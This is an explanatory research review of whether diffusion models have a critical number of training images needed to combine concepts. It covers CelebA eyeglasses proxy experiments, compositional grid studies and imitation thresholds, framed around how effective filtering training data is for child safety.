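*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) argues that plain diffusion models often cannot generate combinations far from their training data, because they estimate noise poorly where they have seen few examples. In one test, the data were points on a plane and the two concepts were fully separable. The distance between the model's output and the correct combination fell from 0.97 with 100 training samples to 0.56 with 1,000 and 0.39 with 10,000. With exact formulas in place of the trained network, the distance was 0.11. The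 improvement is gradual, with no sign of a critical number of samples, although a test of only three dataset sizes could easily miss one.

A more elaborate sampling method worked well with the exact formulas but made the trained model's results worse in this test. This bears on the gap between propensity and capability, because better sampling may not help in a region where a model has not learned what to do. Soiffer and colleagues saw much the same with pictures of rooms. Couches and wall paintings sometimes appeared together, but couches and coffee tables, which both take up floor space, never did in the samples they show, even though about one training picture in 60 contained both. However, they expect models that work on compressed images to do better, and Stable Diffusion is such a model.

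### Whether the jump comes from the scoring

Another objection is that the suddenness may come from how the ability is measured. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this case in 2023 about language models, which seemed to gain some abilities abruptly as they grew. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found that most of the jumps became smooth curves when they replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, though they acknowledged that some jumps could be real.

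All-or-nothing scoring can create a jump in two ways. The first is through a cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the reported success rate as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is an underlying quantity that may improve smoothly and τ is the cut-off. Suppose a classifier rates how clearly each picture shows eyeglasses, the cut-off is 0.5, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.05. As the average rating rises gradually from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of pictures that pass jumps from about 2% to 98%.

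Multiplication can also make gradual improvement look sudden. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) describes the problem as a score of the form xⁿ measured at only a few points. Okawa and colleagues' measure multiplies the three classifiers' probabilities, and they show that a measure that adds the properties instead rises smoothly. But multiplication distorts little for two or three concepts. If a model improves from 0.3 to 0.9 on each of two concepts, the joint rate rises from 0.09 to 0.81. With the same improvement on each word, the rate of getting all the words right in a ten-word sentence would rise from almost zero to 0.35. A very sharp jump in a two-concept experiment is therefore more likely to come from a cut-off or a real change in the model than from multiplication.

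Some sudden changes do seem to be real, at least in language models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 paper, still found a turning point on exam questions after switching to the probability of the correct answer and another continuous measure. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting points split into two groups on a continuous measure: those that had learned to add long numbers and those that had not. Park and colleagues' five shape models diverged in a similar way under ordinary prompting. Averaging the results of such runs can hide this split.

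A good reply to the objection is that, for a harmful combination, only the joint outcome counts. A picture that shows one lawful ingredient without the other is not a partial offence, so giving it half credit doesn't measure anything that anyone wants to prevent. This justifies all-or-nothing scoring as a measure of what a model does now, but does not make it a good guide to how many residual images a filter can leave. A model that draws one ingredient reliably and the other almost well enough to pass can score zero, just like a model that has learned nothing about the second ingredient, but a few more images might be enough for only the first model to pass. A classifier also decides what passes, and a person may still recognise the combination in a picture that the classifier rejects.

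A low rate of combining concepts offers little protection if users can retry as often as they like. If a model gets each of three components right in 10% of its pictures, independently, it gets all three right in 0.1%, which looks like zero on most graphs. But a user who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

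## Experiments with photographs of faces

Kale and colleagues repeated the frequency experiment with photographs of faces, as a proof of concept for a paper that calls for more research on child safety. They describe it in a few paragraphs of an appendix, but it seems to be the only experiment that varies the number of real photographs of one ingredient and gives figures for both propensity and capability.

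### The training sets

The photographs came from CelebA, which contains 202,599 pictures of about 10,000 celebrities. A professional labelling company gave each picture 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "eyeglasses" and "blond hair". *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) points out that the dataset's creators never described how the company worked or how accurate its labels are.

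Kale and colleagues trained each model on 4,000 pictures of people with one hair colour, either blonde or black, and no eyeglasses. They added between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with eyeglasses and a different hair colour. No picture was supposed to show the chosen hair colour and eyeglasses together.

The pictures measured 128 by 128 pixels, and the network had 295 million weights. It learned by flow matching, a method similar to diffusion in which the network estimates the direction from noise towards a clean picture instead of the noise. Each model trained for 700 epochs and took class labels as input instead of text.

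For blonde hair, the researchers generated pictures in two fixed settings, one without a label, and used a detector to find blonde people wearing eyeglasses. They took the higher of the two detection rates as the model's propensity. For black hair, they measured capability with a different sampling procedure.

| Combination with eyeglasses | What the rate measures | Eyeglasses images | Share of training data | Pictures with the combination |
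|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | Capability | 64 | 1.6% | 9% |
| Black hair | Capability | 250 | 5.9% | 27% |
| Blonde hair | Propensity | 750 | 15.8% | about 0.1% |
| Blonde hair | Propensity | 1,000 | 20.0% | 1.5% |

The shares in the table are calculated from the image counts. Kale and colleagues say the 250 images make up 6.2% of the training data, apparently because they divided by the 4,000 hair images instead of the full 4,250.

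### A jump in propensity, a slope in capability

Kale and colleagues describe the fifteenfold rise between 750 and 1,000 images as a sharp threshold. The share of pictures showing the combination, a blonde in eyeglasses, rose from 0.1% to about 1.5%. A model that picked hair and eyeglasses independently, in the proportions of the training data, would show it in 13% of its pictures at 750 images and 16% at 1,000. The real models went from less than a hundredth of that rate to about a tenth of it. This is a substantial change, but the combination was still rare at 1,000 images.

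Capability rose more evenly, from 9% with 64 eyeglasses images to 27% with 250. This is close to the 31% predicted for 250 images by the formula for a single scarce ability, 1 − (1 − q)^k, if 64 images give 9%. Propensity jumped far too steeply to fit the same formula.

Two points cannot establish the shape of a curve. But if these rates are accurate, any critical number for capability lies below 64 images, where Kale and colleagues trained no models. The formula would still give 1.5% at ten images, but nobody has checked whether a real model would.

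### Why the two series are not like for like

Both the hair colour and the sampling procedure changed between the two series, and either could affect the rate. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, a 2026 paper on controlling what a model draws, notes that 97% of the blonde people in CelebA are women, so a model that learns "blonde" from these pictures partly learns "woman". If the people in eyeglasses are mostly men, the model has to separate eyeglasses from gender as well as from hair colour. Black hair may therefore be easier to combine with eyeglasses under either sampling procedure.

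How often a model is measured to produce a combination can also depend heavily on the sampling method. Blond men make up 1% of CelebA, and *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that one steering method produced them in 68.4% of attempts, 21.7 percentage points more than an earlier method. This is not composition, because the training data included blond men.

A clean comparison would test both hair colours with both kinds of sampling at every number of images, but hair colour is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The capability for black hair at 250 images was about 270 times the propensity for blonde hair at 750, even though the first model was trained on a third as many images of people in eyeglasses. Park and colleagues found a similar gap between capability and propensity during training for a single combination of concepts.

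A model's propensity to combine two concepts can therefore have a threshold where its capability does not. A developer who relied on ordinary sampling might wrongly conclude that 750 eyeglasses images is a safe number. The measured capability is also only a lower limit, since another procedure might produce the combination more often.

### Errors in the detector

Occasional mistakes by the detector could produce a rate as low as 0.1%. The natural control is to train a model on no eyeglasses images and measure how often the detector still finds the combination. The appendix reports neither this baseline nor the detector's accuracy. Okawa and colleagues did report the accuracy of their classifiers in their check on CelebA, including 95% for hair colour.

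Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, give an idea of how well such a detector can work. They trained classifiers on CelebA pictures of the same size and reported the accuracy, precision and recall for each property. These figures imply that their main classifier wrongly found eyeglasses on about 0.23% of faces without them. The equivalent rates were 3.4% for blonde hair and 7.7% for black hair.

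If the detector in the face experiment had made mistakes at these rates, and the generated pictures had matched the mix in the training data, it would have reported blondes in eyeglasses in about 0.7% of pictures at 750 images and 0.8% at 1,000, even if no picture showed one. The measured 0.1% is much lower, so the detector was probably more accurate or stricter, though a stricter detector would also miss more real cases.

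The 0.1% at 750 images is also an upper limit on the rate of false detections there. Another 250 eyeglasses images should increase that rate only slightly, so false detections cannot easily account for the 1.5% at 1,000 images. The rise is therefore probably real, but the ratio between the two rates means little, because the true rate at 750 images could be zero.

The capability figures are more vulnerable to this problem, because black hair is harder to identify. When two people separately labelled 1,000 CelebA pictures for Wu and colleagues, they disagreed about black hair in 232 pictures, blonde hair in 101 and eyeglasses in 3. Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of classifier affects measured frequencies more for properties that lie on a spectrum, such as black hair, because many faces fall close to the classifier's cut-off.

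If the sampling procedure had produced only people in eyeglasses whose hair was not black, a classifier as weak as theirs would still have counted 7.7% of the pictures as successes. That error could account for most of the 9% measured at 64 images, but not the 27% measured at 250. The claim that a model can combine the concepts after only 64 images therefore depends heavily on a detector of unknown accuracy. If most of that 9% was error, capability might have a threshold of its own between 64 and 250 images after all.

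The appendix also does not state how many pictures were generated, which affects how precise the propensity figures are. If each model generated 1,000 pictures, the figures would correspond to one detection and 15 detections, and the 95% confidence intervals for the true rates would be from almost zero to 0.6% and from 0.8% to 2.5%. The rate would still have risen, but the increase could be much smaller or larger than fifteenfold. The appendix does not mention repeated training runs either, although Park and colleagues saw large differences under ordinary prompting between models that differed only in their random starting points.

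### Errors in the training labels

Wrong labels can also put the forbidden combination into the training data. Wu and colleagues checked 925 CelebA pictures labeled "no eyeglasses" and found eyeglasses in four of them (0.43%). At that rate, about 17 of 4,000 pictures of blondes labeled "no eyeglasses" would show eyeglasses. Four errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% range runs from about 5 to 44 pictures.

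Some people in the eyeglasses pictures may have the hair colour that the researchers meant to exclude. Wu and colleagues compared 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces and found contradictory labels for blonde hair in 112 pairs and for black hair in 270. Kale and colleagues do not mention correcting the labels, so their models may have learned the combination partly from examples of it.

The hidden examples matter most when there are few eyeglasses images. Alongside 64 eyeglasses images, 17 hidden examples of the combination would be a large addition, and some of the 9% could come from them. They do much less to explain the jump in propensity, because their number among the 4,000 hair images stays the same as the researchers add eyeglasses images. The rate of only 0.1% at 750 eyeglasses images also suggests that there were few hidden examples. Seventeen would make up 0.36% of that training set,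 and a model that reproduced its data faithfully would show the combination at about that rate when sampled without a label.

Hidden examples make the experiment a less pure test of composition but also more realistic, because a developer who filters a web dataset will usually miss some images of the combination and some of the ingredient.

### Other reasons for a low rate

The models may have failed to combine the concepts because they copied their training pictures. A set of 5,000 pictures of this size contains about 246 million colour values, fewer than the network's 295 million weights, and training went through every picture 700 times. Both conditions make copying more likely, and the appendix does not mention a test for it. Zhang and colleagues, who trained on about 160,000 CelebA pictures, tested for copying and found no severe case. If copying was the cause in the face experiment,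 a model trained on far more varied data might need fewer images of the scarce concept to start combining it with others.

The amount of training also varied. Every model trained for 700 epochs, so those with 4,000 eyeglasses images processed almost twice as many pictures in total as those with 64. Okawa and colleagues found that composing a rare concept takes extra training, so the models with the least data may also have trained too briefly. But between 750 and 1,000 images, the total number of pictures processed differs by only about 5%, which is unlikely to have caused the jump.

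Even with plentiful training data, a model may fail to combine concepts. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* includes a CelebA test with three properties, in which the target combination differed from everything in the training data in two of them. Of 100 pictures from a diffusion model, only 27 most closely resembled real photographs of the target combination. The test did not vary the number of training images, so it cannot identify a threshold. It does show that properties of faces are hard to recombine for reasons other than a shortage of images of one property.

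The experiments also differ from a commercial system in their use of class labels. No label in the training data combined blonde hair and eyeglasses, so nobody could ask for both as a user does with a prompt. A text encoder that has already learned from phrases such as "a blonde woman in glasses" might make the request easier to fulfil, but it might also blur the two concepts. Bradley's experiments with simple objects suggest that the form of the labels can matter a great deal, even when the pictures are the same. The measured rates could therefore be too low or too high for a text-to-image model.

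Kale and colleagues consider their result consistent with the threshold that Okawa and colleagues found, but the only similarity is that both experiments showed a jump. The shape model needed about ten blue images, or 0.2% of its data, whereas the face model needed between 750 and 1,000 eyeglasses images, or 16% to 20%. Both the number and the share differ widely, so there is little basis for applying either to a third concept.

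### Partial cleaning as an open problem

Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning of training data may work, "though the bar is high", because 64 images of the cleaned concept still allowed the combination about 10% of the time. The propensity figures support their optimism, and the capability figures support their caution. The capability figures matter more for models that anyone can download. The best method that Creţu and colleagues tested caught 94% of images of children. A filter that caught the same share of 4,000 eyeglasses images would leave 240, almost exactly the number at which the face model combined the concepts in more than a quarter of its pictures.

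They call for tests of how the threshold changes in larger diffusion models. A larger model trained on more varied pictures may need fewer examples of a new concept, but it could also need more, because the same number of examples would make up a much smaller share of its data.

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues list partial cleaning as the first of 15 open problems on their project page, *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*. They ask how cleaning affects a model's ability to depict a concept, and how far imperfect cleaning can guarantee that a model cannot produce CSAM. They want formal guarantees and, in the meantime, tests on harmless datasets to find the limits of cleaning.

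Kale and colleagues' second open problem is whether developers can stop a model from combining particular concepts while leaving it able to draw each one separately. One idea is to keep sensitive images in a separate store that the model draws on, so that the developer can withdraw access. Someone would still have to identify the sensitive images reliably, and harmless pictures may get worse. Another idea is to find and weaken the parts of the network that join the two concepts. Kale and colleagues note that most research on tracing concepts inside networks concerns classifiers and text generators, not image generators.

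Kale and colleagues consider other problems more urgent than these two. They give priority to the misuse of open models, and above all to making models resist further training on abuse imagery. Cleaning the original data cannot prevent that further training.

No replication of the face experiment or published reply to it appears to have come out between July and early October 2026. Two of its authors, Rebecca Portnoff and Virginia Smith, are among the organisers of the NeurIPS workshop *Child Safety in AI* (2026), scheduled for 13 December. The closest later study, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, varies the combinations in the training data instead of making one ingredient scarce. The face experiment does not control those combinations.

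## Experiments that vary which combinations are seen

The face experiment did not control how varied the eyeglasses photographs were, so either quantity or variety could have caused the jump in propensity. A model trained on a thousand pictures of one brown-haired man in the same glasses would be unlikely to learn that the glasses are separate from the man, whereas a hundred pictures of different people in glasses might be enough. If variety matters more than quantity, a developer who only counts the images that a filter missed could badly misjudge the risk.

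### The same number of images in more combinations

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, by Amish Sethi and three colleagues at Princeton University, separates the two most cleanly. They trained small diffusion models on synthetic 64-by-64-pixel pictures of single objects. For each pair of properties, they listed every combination, such as the 32 formed by four shapes and eight colours. They trained a model on some of the combinations and tested it on the rest. Every shape and colour appeared in at least one training combination, so only the combinations were new in the test.

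The researchers varied coverage (the share of the grid that appears in the training data) separately from the number of images per combination. With a fixed total of 15,000 training images, training on 8 combinations gives 1,875 images of each, while training on 24 gives 625. The researchers used simple measuring rules to check the shape and colour in each generated picture, and counted a picture as correct only if both were right. They repeated the comparison with totals of 5,000 and 10,000 images. Accuracy on unseen combinations consistently rose with coverage, even though each combination had fewer images. Adding images without adding combinations brought no consistent gain.

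Another set of models, all trained on about 15,000 images, shows how large the effect can be. The numbers of images per shape in this table are averages calculated from the total.

| Grid | Combinations in training | Colours per shape | Images per shape | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 shapes, 8 colours | 8 of 32 | 2 | 3,750 | 38% |
| 4 shapes, 8 colours | 16 of 32 | 4 | 3,750 | 90% |
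| 4 shapes, 8 colours | 24 of 32 | 6 | 3,750 | 100% |
| 8 shapes, 8 colours | 16 of 64 | 2 | 1,875 | 42% |
| 8 shapes, 8 colours | 32 of 64 | 4 | 1,875 | 100% |
| 4 shapes, 16 colours | 16 of 64 | 4 | 3,750 | 59% |
| 8 shapes, 16 colours | 32 of 128 | 4 | 1,875 | 100% |

In the first three rows, the models saw each shape equally often, yet their accuracy ranged from 38% to 100%, so the number of images per shape cannot explain the difference. With 16 colours and a quarter of the grid, the model with eight shapes did better than the one with four, although it saw each shape half as often. This is probably because each colour appeared on two shapes on average instead of one. Variety may therefore matter for both ingredients. However, the 100% in the last row comes from a single training run, and runs can differ widely. The three runs behind the 38% had a standard deviation of 38 percentage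 points.

Every model that saw each shape in an average of six or more colours got all the unseen combinations right. This does not make six a critical number, because with only 12 cases to compare, Sethi and colleagues could not tell whether the number of colours per shape or the total number of combinations was the better predictor. The necessary variety also depends on the pair of properties. When trained on about a quarter of the possible combinations, models that combined colour with position got each property right in more than 97% of pictures. Models that combined shape with position got the shape right in 13% of pictures at that share, 55% at half and 100% at three quarters. In these tests of other pairs, the total number of images grew with the share of combinations seen, so they do not separate the effect of variety from the effect of image count, as the tests with a fixed number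 of images do.

Shape and number of objects was the only pair in which neither property improved with coverage. Even with three quarters of the grid covered, the shape was right in only 10% of pictures and the count in 46%. The scoring may explain part of this, because some objects touched in 79% of the pictures, and the measuring program treated touching objects as a single object of unknown shape. The grid also had only 12 combinations, which left few to test.

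Two-property grids are an easy test in one respect, because every unseen combination differs from some training combination in just one property. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* treats combinations that differ from the training ones in two properties as more informative. Sethi and colleagues trained one model on four properties at once, and it got all four right on unseen combinations. But it had seen three quarters of the 3,200 possible combinations, so nearly every unseen one would have differed from some training combination in just one property.

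### Scenes with several objects

Jeong and colleagues asked the same question about scenes with more than one object. They built a dataset generator called MOSAIC, which renders three-dimensional spheres and cubes, and used it to set three tasks:

- **Attributes:** draw one sphere and one cube, each in a given colour.
- **Counting:** draw between one and ten spheres of a given colour.
- **Spatial relations:** draw a coloured sphere at a given angle from a brown one.

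Each task pairs two properties with ten values each, which makes a grid of 100 combinations. The researchers held out 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 of the grid's ten diagonals. A diagonal contains every value of both properties exactly once, so removing one takes away one partner from each value but leaves all the values in the data. They then added images of the remaining combinations to restore the dataset to its original size of 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images.

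This design keeps the number of images of each ingredient almost constant. In the largest dataset, about 10,000 pictures show a red sphere, whether it appears with all ten cube colours or with only two. Accuracy on unseen combinations still fell in all three tasks as the researchers held out more combinations. It fell least for attributes, more for counting, and most for spatial relations.

The mistakes followed the same order. When half the combinations were missing, a model asked for a purple object tended to draw a red or blue one, and a model asked for a certain number of spheres usually drew one too many or one too few. These near misses suggest the model had partly learned the concept. The errors in spatial relations had no clear pattern.

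Spatial relations were not hard to learn when the training data included every angle and the model only had to reproduce what it had seen. Accuracy was then above 90% at all dataset sizes. Counting was the difficult task in that setting. In one test with 10,000 images, a model drew a single sphere correctly every time but ten spheres correctly in only 44% of attempts. How well a model draws each ingredient is therefore a poor guide to how well it combines them. This is a problem for Thorn's proposed check, which infers the risk of an illegal combination partly from how well a model produces its lawful parts.

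In a separate test, Jeong and colleagues made some values much rarer than others but held out no combinations, and this scarcity alone did little damage. The rarest sphere colour appeared in only 300 of 10,000 images, but those 300 included all ten cube colours. Average accuracy on the colour task stayed above 90%, although an average over ten colours can hide poor results for the rarest one. In the face experiment, propensity stayed near zero until eyeglasses appeared in more than 15% of the training pictures. The comparison is loose because the colour model only had to reproduce combinations it had seen.

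Jeong and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen combinations improved in every task as the dataset grew from 10,000 to 100,000 images of the same combinations, though they describe the gains as limited. Sethi and colleagues may have seen no consistent gain because they only tripled their data, or because their pictures were simpler. Together, the results suggest that more images help somewhat but cannot fully make up for a lack of variety.

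Jeong and colleagues also checked two other explanations for the failures. Accuracy on unseen combinations levelled off during training, so longer training did not help. Replacing the simple labels with sentences and a ready-made text encoder raised accuracy noticeably, but accuracy still fell as more combinations were missing. It also fell in more realistic scenes, where pairs of everyday objects, such as a dog and a laptop, varied in size and partly hid each other. When asked for a pair it had never seen together, the model often drew only one of the two objects.

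### Adding more of the same data

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) used the same kind of grid in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* to test classifiers, which identify the properties in a picture but cannot draw one, so their results are indirect evidence about image generators. A classifier could recognise a blue triangle that a generator trained on the same pictures fails to draw, and the reverse is also possible.

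They describe each dataset by n, the number of values of each property, and k, the number of partners each value appears with. With n = 3 and k = 1, they increased the training data from 7,500 images to 30,000 on two datasets and to 120,000 on two others. The classifiers were almost perfect on combinations they had seen, but even with four times as much data, their accuracy was still 60–80% lower on unseen ones.

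When k = 1, every colour appears with exactly one shape, so a classifier can identify the shape from the colour alone. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two properties, and more images of the same kind cannot change that. The model from Okawa and colleagues that drew small triangles when asked for small circles had a similar problem. This result is good evidence that more images cannot make up for a complete lack of variety, but it provides little evidence about how quantity and variety trade off once each value has several partners.

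Increasing the number of partners for each value did help, and so did adding more values to the grid while leaving out only one partner for each. When the training data covered between a quarter and three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on unseen ones was 60–80%. When it covered more, accuracy exceeded 90% on most datasets. These figures are optimistic because the researchers deliberately gave the classifiers favourable conditions, such as using the test results to choose the best version of each model.

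Uselis and colleagues also showed why a few combinations can be enough in an ideal case. Suppose that a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, and that this list is the sum of one part for colour and one part for shape:

f(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape).

The difference between a red circle and a red square is then v(circle) − v(square), because the red parts cancel. Adding that difference to a blue square gives a blue circle:

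f(blue circle) = f(blue square) + f(red circle) − f(red square).

A network that has seen the three combinations on the right can work out the fourth. Uselis and colleagues proved that a simple classifier can identify every unseen combination after seeing each value paired with just two others, if the parts are independent enough of one another. With ten colours and ten shapes, each colour would be seen with two shapes and each shape with two colours, so 20 combinations would be enough to identify the other 80.

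The hardest condition in the MOSAIC experiments has this pattern, since holding out eight of ten diagonals leaves each value with two partners. The image generators did badly there, so they probably had not learned this structure or could not use it to generate images. In the classifiers, the structure became strong only when the data covered most of the grid. Large pretrained models had some of it. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, identified colours well from only two partners per value but was weaker on shapes. A model pretrained on web images might therefore need fewer combinations than a small model trained from scratch.

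### How dense the earlier data were

Jeong and colleagues criticise earlier single-object studies, including the one that introduced the critical number, for training models on an unusually dense set of combinations. Those studies often used properties that vary continuously, such as colour given as numerical values, which fills in the space between training examples. Web data are much sparser. Uselis and colleagues searched for noun-adjective pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, and found that most pairs never occurred. If composition depends on dense coverage, a threshold measured on simple shapes could be too low for a model trained on web images.

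The criticism applies less to the experiment with scarce blue objects, where about ten images were enough even though all of them showed large circles. This suggests that a model can sometimes learn a concept from a few similar images if it has already learned from other images that the remaining properties vary independently. A web-trained model has seen people in a very wide range of settings, which might make a rare property of people easy to combine with other concepts. If so, the model could still produce a particular harmful combination even if its training data as a whole covers few of the possible combinations.

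### What this suggests for filtering

None of these researchers studied filtering, so any consequence for it is an inference. If variety matters as it does in the grids, a model could learn more from a few varied images that a filter misses than from many similar ones. Two filters that miss the same number of images could then leave very different risks.

This is a concern because a filter can remove most pictures of a concept and still leave examples in most settings. Suppose 4,000 eyeglasses pictures are spread evenly over 80 settings, 50 in each, and a filter misses 240 of them (6%) at random. The chance that it removes all 50 pictures of a given setting is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%, so about 76 of the 80 settings survive. In real data, some settings would be much rarer than others, and the filter would eliminate more of those. Real detectors also make systematic mistakes. A detector that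 failed mainly on sunglasses at the beach could also miss 240 pictures, but in only a handful of settings, and the model might learn less from them about eyeglasses in general.

In the fixed-budget comparisons, Sethi and colleagues used at least about 150 images per combination, and no ingredient was scarce, so the grid experiments don't establish that three pictures per setting are enough to learn from. Variety may matter only once a model has enough images to learn what the ingredient looks like. In that case, a critical number could still exist, but it would depend on how varied the images are.

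Giving a person an attribute, such as eyeglasses or a hair colour, resembles the colour tasks, which models managed with relatively few combinations. Arranging several people or objects is more like the spatial task, which was harder. A developer who sees a model fail at complicated scenes therefore can't assume that it will also fail to combine two properties of one person. The analogy is imperfect, because a property such as age changes a person's whole appearance.

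A modified version of the face experiment could test the first inference. Researchers would train four groups of models on the same pictures of blondes without glasses, plus either 64 or 512 pictures of people with other hair colours wearing glasses. The pictures with glasses would either all show one kind of person, such as smiling men with brown hair, or be split equally among 16 kinds. If quantity matters more, both groups with 512 of these pictures should generate blondes in glasses more often than the groups with 64. If variety matters more, 64 pictures covering 16 kinds of people should work better than 512 of one kind.

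Such a test looks feasible with existing data. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) divides CelebA into 74 combinations of 14 attributes, including hair colour, smiling, beard and gender, and uses 51 for training and 23 for testing. Researchers would need to avoid the weaknesses of the original face experiment. They would also need to measure both propensity and capability for every group, because variety might affect only how readily a model responds to an ordinary prompt. Repeating the test with a proxy that involves two people would show whether the order of difficulty also holds for photographs.

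## Observation of large models trained on web images

The experiments so far used models small enough to train many times. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimate that finding the threshold for a single concept this way in a commercial-scale model would cost about $10 million if the search covered up to 100,000 images. Even an efficient search, which halves the remaining range each time, would require training about 17 models. A cheaper approach is to take a trained model whose training data are public, count how often many things appear in the data, and check how well the model draws each one.

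Observational studies examine the models and data that matter in practice. But the researchers cannot choose how often a concept appears in the training images, so any other difference between common and rare concepts can affect the result.

### How many pictures of a face or a style

Verma and colleagues looked for what they call the imitation threshold, the number of training images at which a model begins to produce recognisable pictures of a particular person or in a particular artist's style. They compiled four lists of 400 names each, covering celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. For each name, they searched the captions in the training data, then used a recognition program to discard pictures that did not show the person or the artist's work. On average, 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a name passed this check.

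They then generated 1,000 pictures for each name, using five prompts, and measured how closely these resembled the real ones. They sorted the names by number of training images, used a standard algorithm to find where the average resemblance shifted, and took the first shift as the threshold.

| Model | Captioned images in training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
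|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

The shape experiments left open whether a model needs a certain number of images or a certain share of the data. These results favour the number, at least for single concepts. The celebrity thresholds for the smallest and largest datasets are almost the same, although the largest holds about 15 times as many images. As a share of the data, the threshold falls from about 1.6 images per million in the smallest dataset to 0.1 in the largest. Both shares are far smaller than those in the face experiment. The four models also differ in other ways, including their text encoders, so the comparison does not isolate the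 effect of dataset size.

The thresholds are less exact than the results table suggests. When Verma and colleagues repeated the calculation on 1,000 random subsets of the names, the celebrity threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 had a spread of 85 images on either side of 399. The table gives an error of only 3, which matches 85 divided by the square root of 1,000. This is the uncertainty of the average over all the subsets, and using more subsets would shrink it even if the data were no better.

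The choice of analysis matters even more. The study's first version, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), put the threshold for classical artists in Stable Diffusion 1.1 at 112 images, and the later version puts it at 304 for the same model. Between versions, the researchers added the random subsets and began scoring similarity by comparing each generated picture with the ten closest training images instead of all of them.

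The claim that the scores track what people see has better support. Fifteen volunteers rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half from each side of the threshold, without knowing the purpose of the study. The volunteers' verdict on whether the likeness was recognisable matched the celebrity's side of the threshold in 82.5% of cases. An art expert's verdicts matched the threshold for 95% of 20 styles.

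In one test, the researchers did vary the number of images, by training a finished model further on concepts it had never seen. They found that it needed about 250 images of each, and they compare this with an estimate of 234 for the same model without further training. The 2024 version gives 234 as the threshold for politicians in Stable Diffusion 1.1, but the later version revised it to 284, so the agreement is a little looser than they suggest. Further training also differs from training on billions of mixed images, because the model sees the new concept far more often. The 2024 version distinguishes its question from methods that teach a finished model a new concept from a minimal number of examples.

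### The names that did not fit

The models produced recognisable likenesses of some people who seemed to have few training images. The data seemed to contain only 172 pictures of the actress Thandiwe Newton, yet Stable Diffusion 1.1 imitated her much better than it imitated celebrities with similar counts. Verma and colleagues then found another 12,177 pictures whose captions called her Thandie Newton. Most of the other cases had the same explanation. A developer who filtered training data by searching for one name or phrase could also miss images captioned with another.

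The models produced poor likenesses of some other people despite having many training pictures of them. Of 706 pictures of the celebrity Cacee Cobb, only six showed her alone. Verma and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble linking a name to a face when several faces appear together. This may also explain why politicians had lower thresholds than celebrities, since about twice as many of their pictures showed one person. The method assumes that every image of a concept contributes equally to learning it. The researchers say their tests support this assumption, but these cases suggest it holds only roughly.

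These results concern single concepts. The prompts asked for a close-up of a named person or a work in an artist's style, worded so that the face or style would fill most of the picture. The similarity score did not measure whether the model could combine that person with something absent from all their training pictures. Okawa and colleagues found that small models needed more images to use a scarce property in new combinations than to reproduce it, so a threshold of 200 to 700 images could be too low for combining concepts.

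The threshold could also be too high for a broad category. To imitate a celebrity, a model has to reproduce one particular face, but it can use any pair of glasses to depict a person in eyeglasses. Even for faces with fewer training images than the threshold, a low average similarity does not rule out a good likeness among the 1,000 pictures.

### A threshold or a slope

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found no threshold in an earlier and much broader study, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted the images of each of 4,029 concepts, mostly everyday objects, scenes and activities, in five collections of captioned images. An image counted only if both its caption and an automatic tagging program indicated the concept. They then compared the counts with the performance of 24 image generators and ten versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

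Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the count:

score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f),

where f is the number of training images of a concept, and a and b are constants for each model and task. Going from 100 images to 1,000 brings the same improvement as going from 10,000 to 100,000. On such a line, no number of images marks the point where an ability begins.

This trend can fit with a critical number of images, because Udandarao and colleagues averaged the scores of many concepts with similar counts. Suppose each concept has its own sharp threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 100,000 images. A quarter of the concepts would have passed their thresholds at 100 images, half at 1,000 and three quarters at 10,000. The average score would rise in a straight line on that scale, even though each concept's score jumped. The trend is therefore compatible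 with either gradual learning or thresholds that differ enormously between concepts. If thresholds do differ that much, one measured on a proxy would be a poor guide to any other concept.

The scores used for image generators make the result harder to interpret. The main analysis used an automatic rating of how attractive the pictures were, so an attractive picture of the wrong bird would score well. Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends for human ratings and for a measure of how well a picture fits its prompt. The prompt measure relies on CLIP, which the same study found to be worse at recognising rare concepts, so some of the low scores for rare concepts could be due to CLIP's errors.

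They ran two further checks, but only on models that match images with text. The trend remained after they removed the 50 million training images, out of 200 million, that were most similar to the test images. It also appeared in models trained only on synthetic images and captions. These checks make it less likely that the trend comes from overlap between training and test data, or from some peculiarity of web photographs.

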